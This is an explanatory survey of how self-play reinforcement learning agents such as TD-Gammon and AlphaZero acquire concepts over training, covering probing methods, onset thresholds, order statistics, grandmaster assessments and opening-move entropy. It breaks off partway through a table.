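# The order in which self-play and reinforcement learning agents acquire concepts and strategies

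## How agents learn by playing themselves, and how the order is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes a situation, acts, and eventually receives a number that scores the result. Nobody shows it the right action. Over thousands or millions of attempts, a training procedure makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. In games, the agent usually practises by self-play, against itself, its earlier versions, or other agents training alongside it.

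Agents of this kind learn different skills at different times. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that the chess program's evaluations depended mainly on material, the worth of the pieces on each side, well before king safety counted for much. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues counted six stages of strategy in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which agents built forts before they used ramps. Researchers would like to know what determines such an order, whether it stays the same when they repeat the training, and whether people learned the same things in the same sequence. To answer these questions, they have to date when each skill appears, and the method they use can change the order.

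### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program from the early 1990s, a small system to which most of the basic terms already apply. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board ("bearing off") wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point hold it and block the opponent. Each roll is one of 21 dice combinations, each with about 20 legal moves, so a program cannot look far ahead and depends on evaluating the current position well.

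TD-Gammon evaluated positions with a neural network. The network took the board as a list of numbers and estimated how likely each side was to win, either normally or by a large enough margin to double the stake. An estimate of how well an agent will do from a given situation is called a value function. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. TD-Gammon had no separate policy network. It scored every position it could reach with the current roll and played the move with the highest score, so any improvement in the value function immediately changed its play.

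The difficulty in training such a network is that the reward arrives only when the game is over, and somebody has to decide which of fifty or so earlier moves deserve the credit. Temporal difference learning gets round this by using the next estimate as a stand-in for the result. If the network puts White's chances at 0.60 before a roll and at 0.45 after it, the earlier figure was probably too high, and training lowers it slightly. The rule is

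$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and *Y* with subscript *t* for its estimate at step *t*. The constant α keeps each change small. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate at step *k*. The sum spreads the correction back over earlier positions, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast it fades. With λ at 0.7, the position one step back gets 70% of the correction and the position two steps back gets 49%. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, which is the only way the score enters the calculation.

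The same network chose the moves for both sides from the first game, when its weights were random. The early play was terrible, and games ran to hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play. They still ended, because pieces move backwards only when an opponent hits them. The dice also led to positions that the network would not have sought out, which Tesauro thought was important. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play may cover only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself, and he pointed to earlier failures of this sort in checkers and Go.

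Training runs differ because the starting weights and dice rolls are random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs with different seeds are repeats of the same experiment. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that researchers save at a known point in training so they can later examine what the agent could do at that time.

The networks that received only the raw board as input learned elementary tactics within the first few thousand games: hitting the opponent, leaving no exposed blots, building new points, and bearing off as many checkers as possible. They learned more sophisticated concepts after several tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games.

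Tesauro noticed that a linear function of the inputs can express all of the early concepts. Such a function adds up a fixed value for each feature, such as a penalty for a blot or a bonus for a point, whatever else is on the board. Later concepts depend on context, which fixed values cannot capture. For example, holding the 7 point (the seventh from the end of one's own track) is useful as a block and a landing place while there are still other checkers to bring home, but becomes a liability once they are all in. By Tesauro's account, play at the linear stage was already good enough to beat typical human beginners.

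This evidence about order is suggestive but fairly loose. Tesauro gives only round numbers for when the skills appear, sets no threshold for having learned one, and does not compare the sequence across random seeds. He offers the linear-first account only as what "appears to be happening".

His evidence on what people learned from the program is more concrete. Later versions, with hand-designed input features and some look-ahead, played nearly as well as the best players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which moves one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and risks a hit for the chance of a strong position. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout analysis that favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers instead. In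 a rollout, the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play.

### Adding search

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the look-ahead in those later versions to a design from the 1950s, in which a search function tries out continuations and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. AlphaZero and its relatives use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations, whereas older methods tried to cover them all. The program follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring those that the network rates highly and those that have done well so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program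 averages the value into the record of every position along the line. After many passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The network in these programs outputs both a value and a policy prior, which is the set of move probabilities before any search. When an agent learned something can depend on whether search is counted, because a program may find a mating attack by search at a stage when its network alone would miss it. McGrath and colleagues used only the prior to study changing behaviour, so their dates show when the network learned. Dates taken from full games with search would apply to the network and search together.

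### Two ways of dating a skill

The more direct method is to observe what the agent does. Researchers can count how often it takes an action, measure how likely its policy is to choose that action in a fixed set of positions, or record who wins. In self-play, an agent that always meets an equal wins about half its games however much both have improved, so win rates are a consistent measure of progress only against fixed opponents. Baker and colleagues also found that a team's reward need not change when it discovers a new skill. They tracked the stages of hide-and-seek by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and counting how many they locked in place, separately for the preparation period and the game proper. The separation was necessary because a ramp moves both when a hider drags it out of reach during preparation and when a seeker later uses it to get into a fort.

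The other method looks inside the network. For any position the network computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple model that tries to read a concept, such as material balance or a threat of mate, from that list. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe's guess is

$$\hat{c}=a\cdot h+b$$

where the researchers fit *a* and *b* on positions for which they know the right answer, then test the probe on positions it has not seen. Conventional chess engines compute many human concepts already, so labels are cheap. McGrath and colleagues could run probes at every block of AlphaZero's network and at many checkpoints, and draw what they call what-when-where plots: which concept, at what time in training, at what depth.

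A probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the concept or does not use it. Some concepts can be read directly from the raw input; the number of blots in TD-Gammon would be one example. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes with probes on the raw input and looked for a gain. A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control from language research, in which the experimenter assigns random labels and checks whether the probe can learn those too. To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers can delete the direction in the activations that carries it and see whether performance drops. Without an intervention of this kind, a probe shows only when a concept became readable, and the agent's play may change earlier or later.

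### Thresholds and checkpoints

Either method produces a curve of scores over training time. Researchers usually define a skill's onset as the first checkpoint at which its score passes a stated threshold, so the order in which skills appear can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose an agent's skill A climbs steadily from 0 to 100% over 100,000 games, while its skill B stays at zero until game 40,000 and then climbs steadily to 100% by game 50,000. At a threshold of 20%, A comes first, at game 20,000 compared with 42,000 for B. At a threshold of 80%, B comes first, at game 48,000 compared with 80,000 for A.

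The definition of onset can change how stable the order appears, as a study of language models shows, though these learn differently, by predicting text. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when models of various sizes and makes learned simple tasks such as copying, pluralising and translating a word. When onset meant 50% accuracy, the orders in different models agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). When onset meant half of each model's own best score, the average fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relative measure misleads, because a weak model can reach half of its low best score early without being able to do the task. That seems right for their purpose, but a claim that the order is stable is incomplete without the threshold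 used to measure it.

Checkpoints add another source of error. If the network in the example above is saved every 20,000 games and the threshold is 50%, both skills are dated to 60,000 games, though B passed the threshold at 45,000 and A at 50,000. Developmental psychologists face the same problem. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, had parents keep daily diaries of 32 infant motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, and then removed entries to imitate less frequent observation. In the daily records, only 15.7% of the series showed a single switch from absent to present. Most skills came and went, switching about 13 times on average. When the same series were thinned to one observation a month, 92.7% appeared to show a single switch. The estimated onsets were off by 15 days on average, and were more often late than early.

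Unlike an infant, a network checkpoint can be tested any number of times, but the lessons about spacing and relapses still apply. A skill may pass the threshold, drop below it and return, and the first crossing may then be much earlier than the first lasting one. For one of their comparisons, Liu and colleagues required a task to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

Sharp onsets may also be artifacts of scoring. If an answer counts only when every part is right, the score can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts this explanation for some reported cases but rejects it as a general one, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures within single runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that among small models that learned to add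 numbers, results from different seeds fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score. An average over seeds can therefore fall between clusters, where there are hardly any runs, so individual curves are more useful than their mean for studying the order in which agents acquire concepts.

### Comparing two orders

Once each run has a list of onsets, the lists need comparing. Kendall's tau does this by pairs. Take every pair of skills and ask whether both runs put them in the same order. With *C* pairs that agree, *D* pairs that disagree and *n* skills,

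$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed orders. If one run learns A, B, C, D and another learns A, C, B, D, the runs agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Widely spaced checkpoints produce many ties, which require a corrected version of tau. Liu and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which is calculated from differences in rank and gives 0.8 for the same two orders, so figures from the two measures are not interchangeable.

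An agreement of 0.67 is not high for four unrelated skills, because a second run would match the first at least that well by chance one time in six. Four skills can be learned in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely if nothing favours one over another. One of these orders matches the first run exactly, and three more differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives 0.67. With ten skills, agreement this high would be rare by chance.

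If each of the four skills requires the one before it, only one order is possible. Every run that acquires all four will follow that order, so tau will be 1 for every pair of runs, and this perfect score is almost no evidence about the learner. Most real cases fall between this and having no prerequisites. If skill A is necessary for B, C and D, and there are no other prerequisites, six orders are possible. Two random runs will always agree on the order of three of the six pairs of skills and will agree on each of the rest half the time, so their average tau is already 0.5. Observed agreement is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what the prerequisites alone would produce.

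Experimenters can also be wrong about which tasks are prerequisites for others. Liu and colleagues built some of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. In 22 of 76 cases, the chained task was learned before at least one of its parts. A baseline should therefore count only the dependencies that no agent could avoid.

### What could fix an order

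The first possible cause of the order is that the environment imposes prerequisites. In a crafting game, for example, no agent can mine stone before it has a pickaxe, however it learns. Other prerequisites are softer, and without them a skill is possible but useless.

Opponents can also make a skill useless or suddenly valuable. In hide-and-seek, the rules allow a seeker to push a ramp from the first day of training, but it has no reason to do so until the hiders have built a fort with walls to get over. Baker and colleagues attribute the stages they observed to this kind of pressure. They use the term autocurriculum for the process in which agents adapt to one another and so keep setting each other new tasks. If opponents are the cause, training against opponents that never change should end the sequence early.

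The learner's own biases also affect the order. Tesauro's linear concepts are the classic example of a bias towards simple functions, which he had also seen in networks that learn from labelled examples, without an opponent. The effect of such a bias depends on the training data. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, showed that image-classifying networks, even ones of different design, learn the same examples first on all the common benchmarks. On some artificial datasets the shared order disappeared, and on the ordinary ones other learning methods could follow a different order. What counts as simple also depends on the input encoding. "Blots are bad" is linear in backgammon because of the way TD-Gammon encodes the board. Tesauro expected a linear function of the raw board to do much worse in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on its relations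 to other pieces.

The three causes are hard to separate in a single run. TD-Gammon's early skills were linear, but they were also the skills that work against an opponent who leaves many blots, as a nearly random player does. Fine judgement about the 7 point may have required a better opponent as well as a better network. Separating these two causes would require changing the learner while holding the game and the opponents fixed, or changing the opponents while keeping the same learner.

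### Three meanings of recapitulation

People who watch these sequences often find them familiar. The claim that agents repeat the human order is called recapitulation. It can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Historical recapitulation compares an agent's training with how a culture's knowledge developed, such as the succession of openings that chess masters preferred over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that AlphaZero "doesn't recapitulate human history", though they also found similarities. Once analyses by strong programs are published, human players follow them, as backgammon players did within about three years of Robertie's article, so later agreement between people and machines is no longer independent.

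Individual recapitulation compares the agent with one person progressing from novice to expert. A school curriculum is sometimes the closest available record of that progress. Liu and colleagues cite Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), who found that language models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even though the training data come in random order. But a curriculum is the order in which teachers present skills, and pupils may master them in a different order.

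Developmental recapitulation is about children, whose bodies and brains are growing while they learn. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) compared the language model GPT-2 at successive points in its training with 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. The models tended to learn linguistic skills in a systematic order and shared some but not all stages with the children. They also learned these skills in parallel. Their performance on the tasks they mastered last had been improving since the first training steps, so a late onset in these models followed a long, gradual improvement.

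## Chess: when AlphaZero's network acquires human concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. It started from random weights and trained on no human games, so any human chess concepts its network represents cannot come from imitation. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts in the chess network throughout its training. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, also studied its games.

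### The network and its training

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Twelve grids mark where each side's pawns, knights and other pieces stand, and others record information such as castling rights. The stack also includes the seven preceding positions. This input then passes through 20 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the numbers it received, so information can pass through many blocks unchanged. Each block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. One branch after the last block produces the policy prior, and another produces the value, an expected result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).

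Training ran for one million steps. Each step used 4,096 of the most recent million self-play positions to adjust the weights, moving the prior closer to the tree search's choices and the value closer to the game's result. The search used 800 simulations per move. After every 1,000 steps, an updated copy of the network took over the self-play games.

### Probing for chess concepts

A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a position. McGrath and colleagues took many of theirs from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up hand-written scores for material, king safety, threats, mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces attack), space and other features. The team wrote another 116 concepts, mostly narrower ones such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They drew positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, training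 each probe on up to 100,000 distinct positions and testing it on about 30,000 others.

With 16,384 activations to draw on, an ordinary linear probe could fit a good deal by accident. The probes were therefore sparse. For activations *h* and concept values *c* over *N* positions, the researchers chose the weights *a* and *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a\cdot h_n+b-c_n)^2+\lambda\,(\lVert a\rVert_1+|b|)$$

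The first term is the average squared error. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most of the weights to zero. A concept therefore scores well only if a fairly small number of activations are enough to predict it.

The score is the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

where the hat marks the probe's guess and the bar marks the average. If guessing the average every time leaves squared errors that add up to 100, and the probe's errors add up to 25, *r*² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts the team used accuracy, rescaled so that coin-tossing scores 0 and 75% correct scores 0.5.

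Each what-when-where plot shows one concept's probe scores as a surface over training time and network depth, with a separate probe for each point. The scores over time at a fixed block show when the concept became readable, and the scores across blocks at a late checkpoint show where the network computes it. Two controls lie along the plot's edges, where depth zero is the raw input and step zero is a network with random weights. In a third control, probes trained to predict random numbers score zero everywhere.

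### A shared window

The score for Stockfish's total evaluation is very low at first and rises substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it exceeds 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, and by 128,000 it has levelled off. Scores for many other concepts stay low until around 32,000 steps and then climb together, so the probes show concepts being learned in a shared burst more than one after another. AlphaZero's preferences among opening moves also begin to shift in this period.

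In the trained network, the score for being able to capture the enemy queen rises over the first several blocks. Each block combines only neighbouring squares, so a bishop's long diagonal takes several blocks to work out. The score for a mate threat, meaning the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, keeps rising through the whole network. The network has apparently learned to look at least one move ahead without tree search.

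McGrath and colleagues found further signs of this in the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out an imminent capture because its search will play out the exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to have already included the capture in its assessment.

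A drop in probe accuracy is harder to interpret. After about 100,000 steps, linear probes predict Stockfish's material score less accurately from the later blocks. Their accuracy for threats and for imbalance (which mix of pieces each side has) also peaks early in the network and then drops. Material still affected AlphaZero's evaluations, so the later blocks may have combined these concepts into something else, or stored them in a form that a linear probe misses. Probing only the last block would therefore give a wrong account of when the network acquired them.

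Some concepts never became readable, and many of those concern pawns. There are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a sparse probe may have particular difficulty with them. By contrast, the number of pieces a player has is readable from the input before any training.

### What the evaluation depends on

To see which concepts the network's judgement follows, the team reversed the direction of the analysis and tried to predict AlphaZero's value from them:

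$$\hat{v}=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

*c* is the list of concept values for a position, and *w* is the list of weights to fit. The tanh function squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero's network does. The researchers fitted new weights at each checkpoint. They had divided each concept by its standard deviation, so the weights can be compared with one another.

The first analysis used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 steps, the resulting piece values had settled near those beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

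Of the six broader Stockfish concepts used in the 2021 preprint, material is the first to enter AlphaZero's evaluation, at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow from 32,000 steps. Space gets a small weight late in training, and imbalance contributes almost nothing.

The journal version (McGrath et al., 2022) covers three seeds with confidence intervals, and some onset times differ from those in the earlier version. Material and space now come first, with weights that differ significantly from zero at 2,000 steps, whereas space was previously last. King safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000. A tiny weight can be significant if it is consistent enough across runs, so the two versions in effect use different thresholds for onset. Material comes before king safety, threats and mobility in both,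 which makes this the most reliable part of the order. Imbalance gains a slight weight at 32,000 steps and soon loses it.

The weights also need careful interpretation because the concepts overlap. A player with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so the early weight on material may include some of mobility's influence. The weights also describe how AlphaZero evaluates positions from human games. A network at 2,000 steps has trained on few such positions, since its own games are still close to random.

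The network may have learned material first for either of the reasons that fit TD-Gammon's early skills. Material is simple because it is a fixed sum over the pieces on the board, whereas king safety depends on how pieces stand in relation to one another. Material is also useful against a weak opponent. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* that almost random players win by accident, and that the side with more pieces wins this way more often because it controls more squares.

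### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik received games between versions of AlphaZero saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, with 100 games for each neighbouring pair. He described the differences before seeing any of the measurements. Nothing suggests that he was blind to which version was playing.

In his view, the version at 16,000 steps had a crude idea of material and lost pieces by misjudging complicated exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. Material already had weight in the evaluation at 16,000 steps, so AlphaZero had acquired the concept some time before it could use it well.

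Kramnik thought the main change between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The 32,000-step version overrated its own attacks and underrated its opponent's. He also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect. He saw king safety improve further between 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The 128,000-step version could predict which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames.

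His account and the value weights agree on material first and king safety later, which is worth something because he reached his view separately. The size of the jumps limits it, though. McGrath and colleagues report that the version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, and that the version at 64,000 then won 79, drew 20 and lost one against the one at 32,000. When one player is that much better, many descriptions of the difference will seem right. (For the last pair they give 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.)

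### Did tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win pieces or give mate. Positional play is about slower advantages, such as better-placed pieces, that may help only many moves later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that search depth explains this order. An untrained network gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search is spread too widely to go deep. As the network learns to give bad moves low probabilities, the same 800 simulations reach further ahead and can reveal long-term advantages.

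To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones, all equal for both sides according to opening theory. Versions of AlphaZero played 100 games from each opening with about a second of search per move, so the results reflect the network and search together.

The team converted the results into Elo, the rating scale for chess players. If *S* is the later version's score, with a draw worth half a win, the rating gap is

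$$\Delta=400\,\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

The figures in the table come from applying this to the published percentages. The second row gives 341, whereas McGrath and colleagues report 343. The last column shows how many games the later version won for each game it lost.

| Versions (steps) | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo gap | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 89.1% | 365 | 20 |
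| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 87.7% | 341 | 64 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 70.6% | 152 | 4.3 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 67.0% | 123 | 9.9 |

In both comparisons, the later version gained more in tactical openings, by 24 points in the first and 29 in the second. If all the games were independent, the standard errors of those differences would be about 18 and 12 points, so the first difference could easily be chance. The second seems more reliable, but the true uncertainty in both is larger than these standard errors because games from the same opening resemble one another and there were only ten openings of each kind.

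Draws are a bigger problem, because quiet openings produce more of them and every draw pulls the score towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo gap. Counting only decisive games reverses the result. The later version was then more dominant in the positional openings, with 64 wins per loss against 20 in the first comparison and 9.9 against 4.3 in the second. Ignoring draws is not obviously right either, since holding a draw from a worse position takes skill. But the difference is poor support for the conjecture if its direction depends on how draws are treated.

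Even at face value, the Elo gaps don't fit well with the idea that positional skill simply came later than tactical skill. The tactical lead in improvement had grown slightly by 128,000 steps, whereas one would expect positional gains to become larger than tactical gains at some point and start to close the gap. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial and say other explanations are possible, and the journal version leaves the experiment out of its main text. A better test would give every checkpoint the same tactical and positional problems, with and without search.

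### How far the order repeats

The first probe results came from a single training run. McGrath and colleagues repeated all the probes on a second run with a different seed and found that concepts developed in a remarkably consistent way. They present both sets of plots for visual comparison but report no rank correlation. The analysis of value weights covers three seeds, and Kramnik read games from one run. Runs do differ in some ways, and four of them split evenly over the best reply to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening.

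No rule of chess makes material a prerequisite for king safety, so agreement between seeds is informative. But all the runs used the same network design and training settings, which had produced the strongest program. The researchers expect the onsets to move if the self-play games switched to new copies of the network more or less often. They ruled out the random games at the start of training as the cause of the burst, because training uses up the million positions from those games in fewer than 250 steps.

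The wide spacing of the dates is a bigger problem for working out the order. Most dates are at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 steps, each double the last. A concept dated to 32,000 steps may have become readable at any time in the preceding 16,000, and AlphaZero improved so much over those steps that the later version won every game against the earlier one. If king safety, threats and mobility became readable one after another in that period, the dates would not show their order.

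DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders have studied Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program with public checkpoints and computing power supplied by volunteers. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, probed 12 checkpoints of a Leela network with AlphaZero's 20-block design. Of the eight concepts they tested, being in check was the first to become strongly readable, and threats to either queen followed soon after. They compared their plots with AlphaZero's, again by eye, and described the similarity as striking. Because the number of games per version varied, they could not match the timing in Leela to AlphaZero's training steps.

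In Hammersborg and Strümke's 2022 experiments on smaller boards, the concepts an agent learned varied considerably with the set-up. On a 4 × 5 board, the agent first learned to represent a material advantage, then a threat to the queen after about 30 rounds of training, and then a possible mate after about 50. It represented being in check only weakly throughout training, although it eventually drew almost every game, which is the correct result on that board. On a 6 × 6 board, an agent with a larger network that had skip connections like AlphaZero's did learn to represent check. But material advantage and mate threats were readable in that network before training started, so they have no onset. Hammersborg and Strümke changed the board and the network together and report only one agent for each set-up, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

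Before any of these concepts, a network has to learn which moves are legal. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that another chess network first learned to move its own pieces, then to find one legal move, and then to find them all. These stages could hardly come in a different order, because every legal move is a move of one's own piece, and a player who finds all the legal moves has found one. The network reached each of the last two stages sooner on familiar kinds of position than on unfamiliar ones, which is more informative than the order.

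### From reading concepts to intervening on them

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention, which is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board tends to change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Changing the network's activations instead may put it into a state that never occurs in play, and its output may then mean little.

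Later researchers have made such interventions on Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) combines probes with causal tests and concludes that in many tactically complex positions, the network's choice of move depends on some form of look-ahead along a line of play. This strengthens the case that AlphaZero's mate-threat scores reflect real look-ahead, though the two networks have different designs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces parts of Leela with simpler, interpretable components and traces tactical considerations through them. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned habits in Leela's choice of moves can override its look-ahead, so the network doesn't always act on what it computes.

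These studies examine finished networks, so they provide little evidence about when anything was learned. The same is true of two recent papers on chess networks with an adjustable skill level. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tests for 172 concepts, 40 of them based on McGrath and colleagues' list, at different skill settings of the network Maia-2. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines which layers matter as the setting rises. The weights stay the same at every setting, so the progression from weak to strong play may not match the order in which the network learned. A network that can imitate a beginner need not have played like one at an earlier checkpoint.

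The concepts a chess network learns may not generalize to unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for strategic concepts in a network that plays without search at a rating of about 2750, which is world-class for a person. The same network falls close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting back row. The probes of AlphaZero used only positions from ordinary human games, so they may show only when its network acquired concepts that work in positions like those.

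### Concepts absent from human games

All these probes test for concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that people lacked. To find late-learned ideas, they collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, tree search produced the line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rated lower. The researchers looked for a sparse direction in the activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the others at every step, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

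They kept a candidate only if it was novel and another player could learn it from examples. A candidate counted as novel if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than activations from grandmasters' games did. To test whether the concept could be taught, they trained an early AlphaZero checkpoint to match the final network's moves in positions that illustrated it. The checkpoint then had to do better in new positions of the same kind. Choosing a checkpoint that did not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those left after the teaching tests.

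In one of the surviving examples, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a square near the enemy king, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to move it directly. The pawn move leaves a weakness that later lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The trade loses three points by ordinary piece values, so AlphaZero is putting a concept from the end of training ahead of piece values, which it learned first.

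Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, attempted puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but the changes they describe imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the result is less certain than their figure suggests.

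The study also had no comparison group that worked on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it suggests that strong players can learn at least some of these ideas from a few examples.

The lessons given to the early checkpoint may be more informative about the order of learning. In the reported results, the student was AlphaZero at 16,000 steps, which Kramnik thought had only a crude idea of material. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it handled new positions of the same kind as well as AlphaZero normally did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. It learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games labelled with the final network's moves. For these concepts, the early network could therefore have learned the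 right moves long before it did through self-play. The delay seems to have depended on which positions and moves came up in training, although the researchers had kept only concepts that could be taught this way.

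## Chess openings: four training runs against five centuries of human games

Chess players have recorded their games for more than five hundred years, so openings allow an unusually direct comparison between an agent's training and the history of a human skill. McGrath and colleagues took AlphaZero's policy prior at checkpoints throughout a million training steps, then used games from the ChessBase archive to count how often people played the same moves in different periods.

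The human sample contains few early games. The oldest was played in Valencia in 1475, and only 135 date from before 1800. There are 1,175 games from the next fifty years, 9,615 from 1850 to 1900, and roughly 10,000 from each decade after that. For 1900 to 1970, the researchers chose games at random, leaving out those shorter than 20 moves. From 1970, they took games by the highest-rated players. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) reports that people saved only the interesting games before the 1950s. Some of the apparent change in human openings may therefore come from changes in which games were saved and sampled.

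### First-move entropy

White has 20 legal first moves. The move 1.e4 advances the pawn in front of the king two squares, 1.d4 does the same with the pawn in front of the queen, and 1.Nf3 brings out a knight. In chess notation, N stands for knight and B for bishop, pawn moves have no piece letter, and three dots mark a move by Black.

Entropy measures how evenly a player, or a group of players, spreads its choices. If move *i* has probability *p* with subscript *i*, the entropy in bits is

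$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A player who always makes the same move has an entropy of 0. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Two moves with probabilities of 94% and 6% give about 0.33 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy *H* gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

| Source of first moves | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
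|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, first run | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, second run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, third run | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

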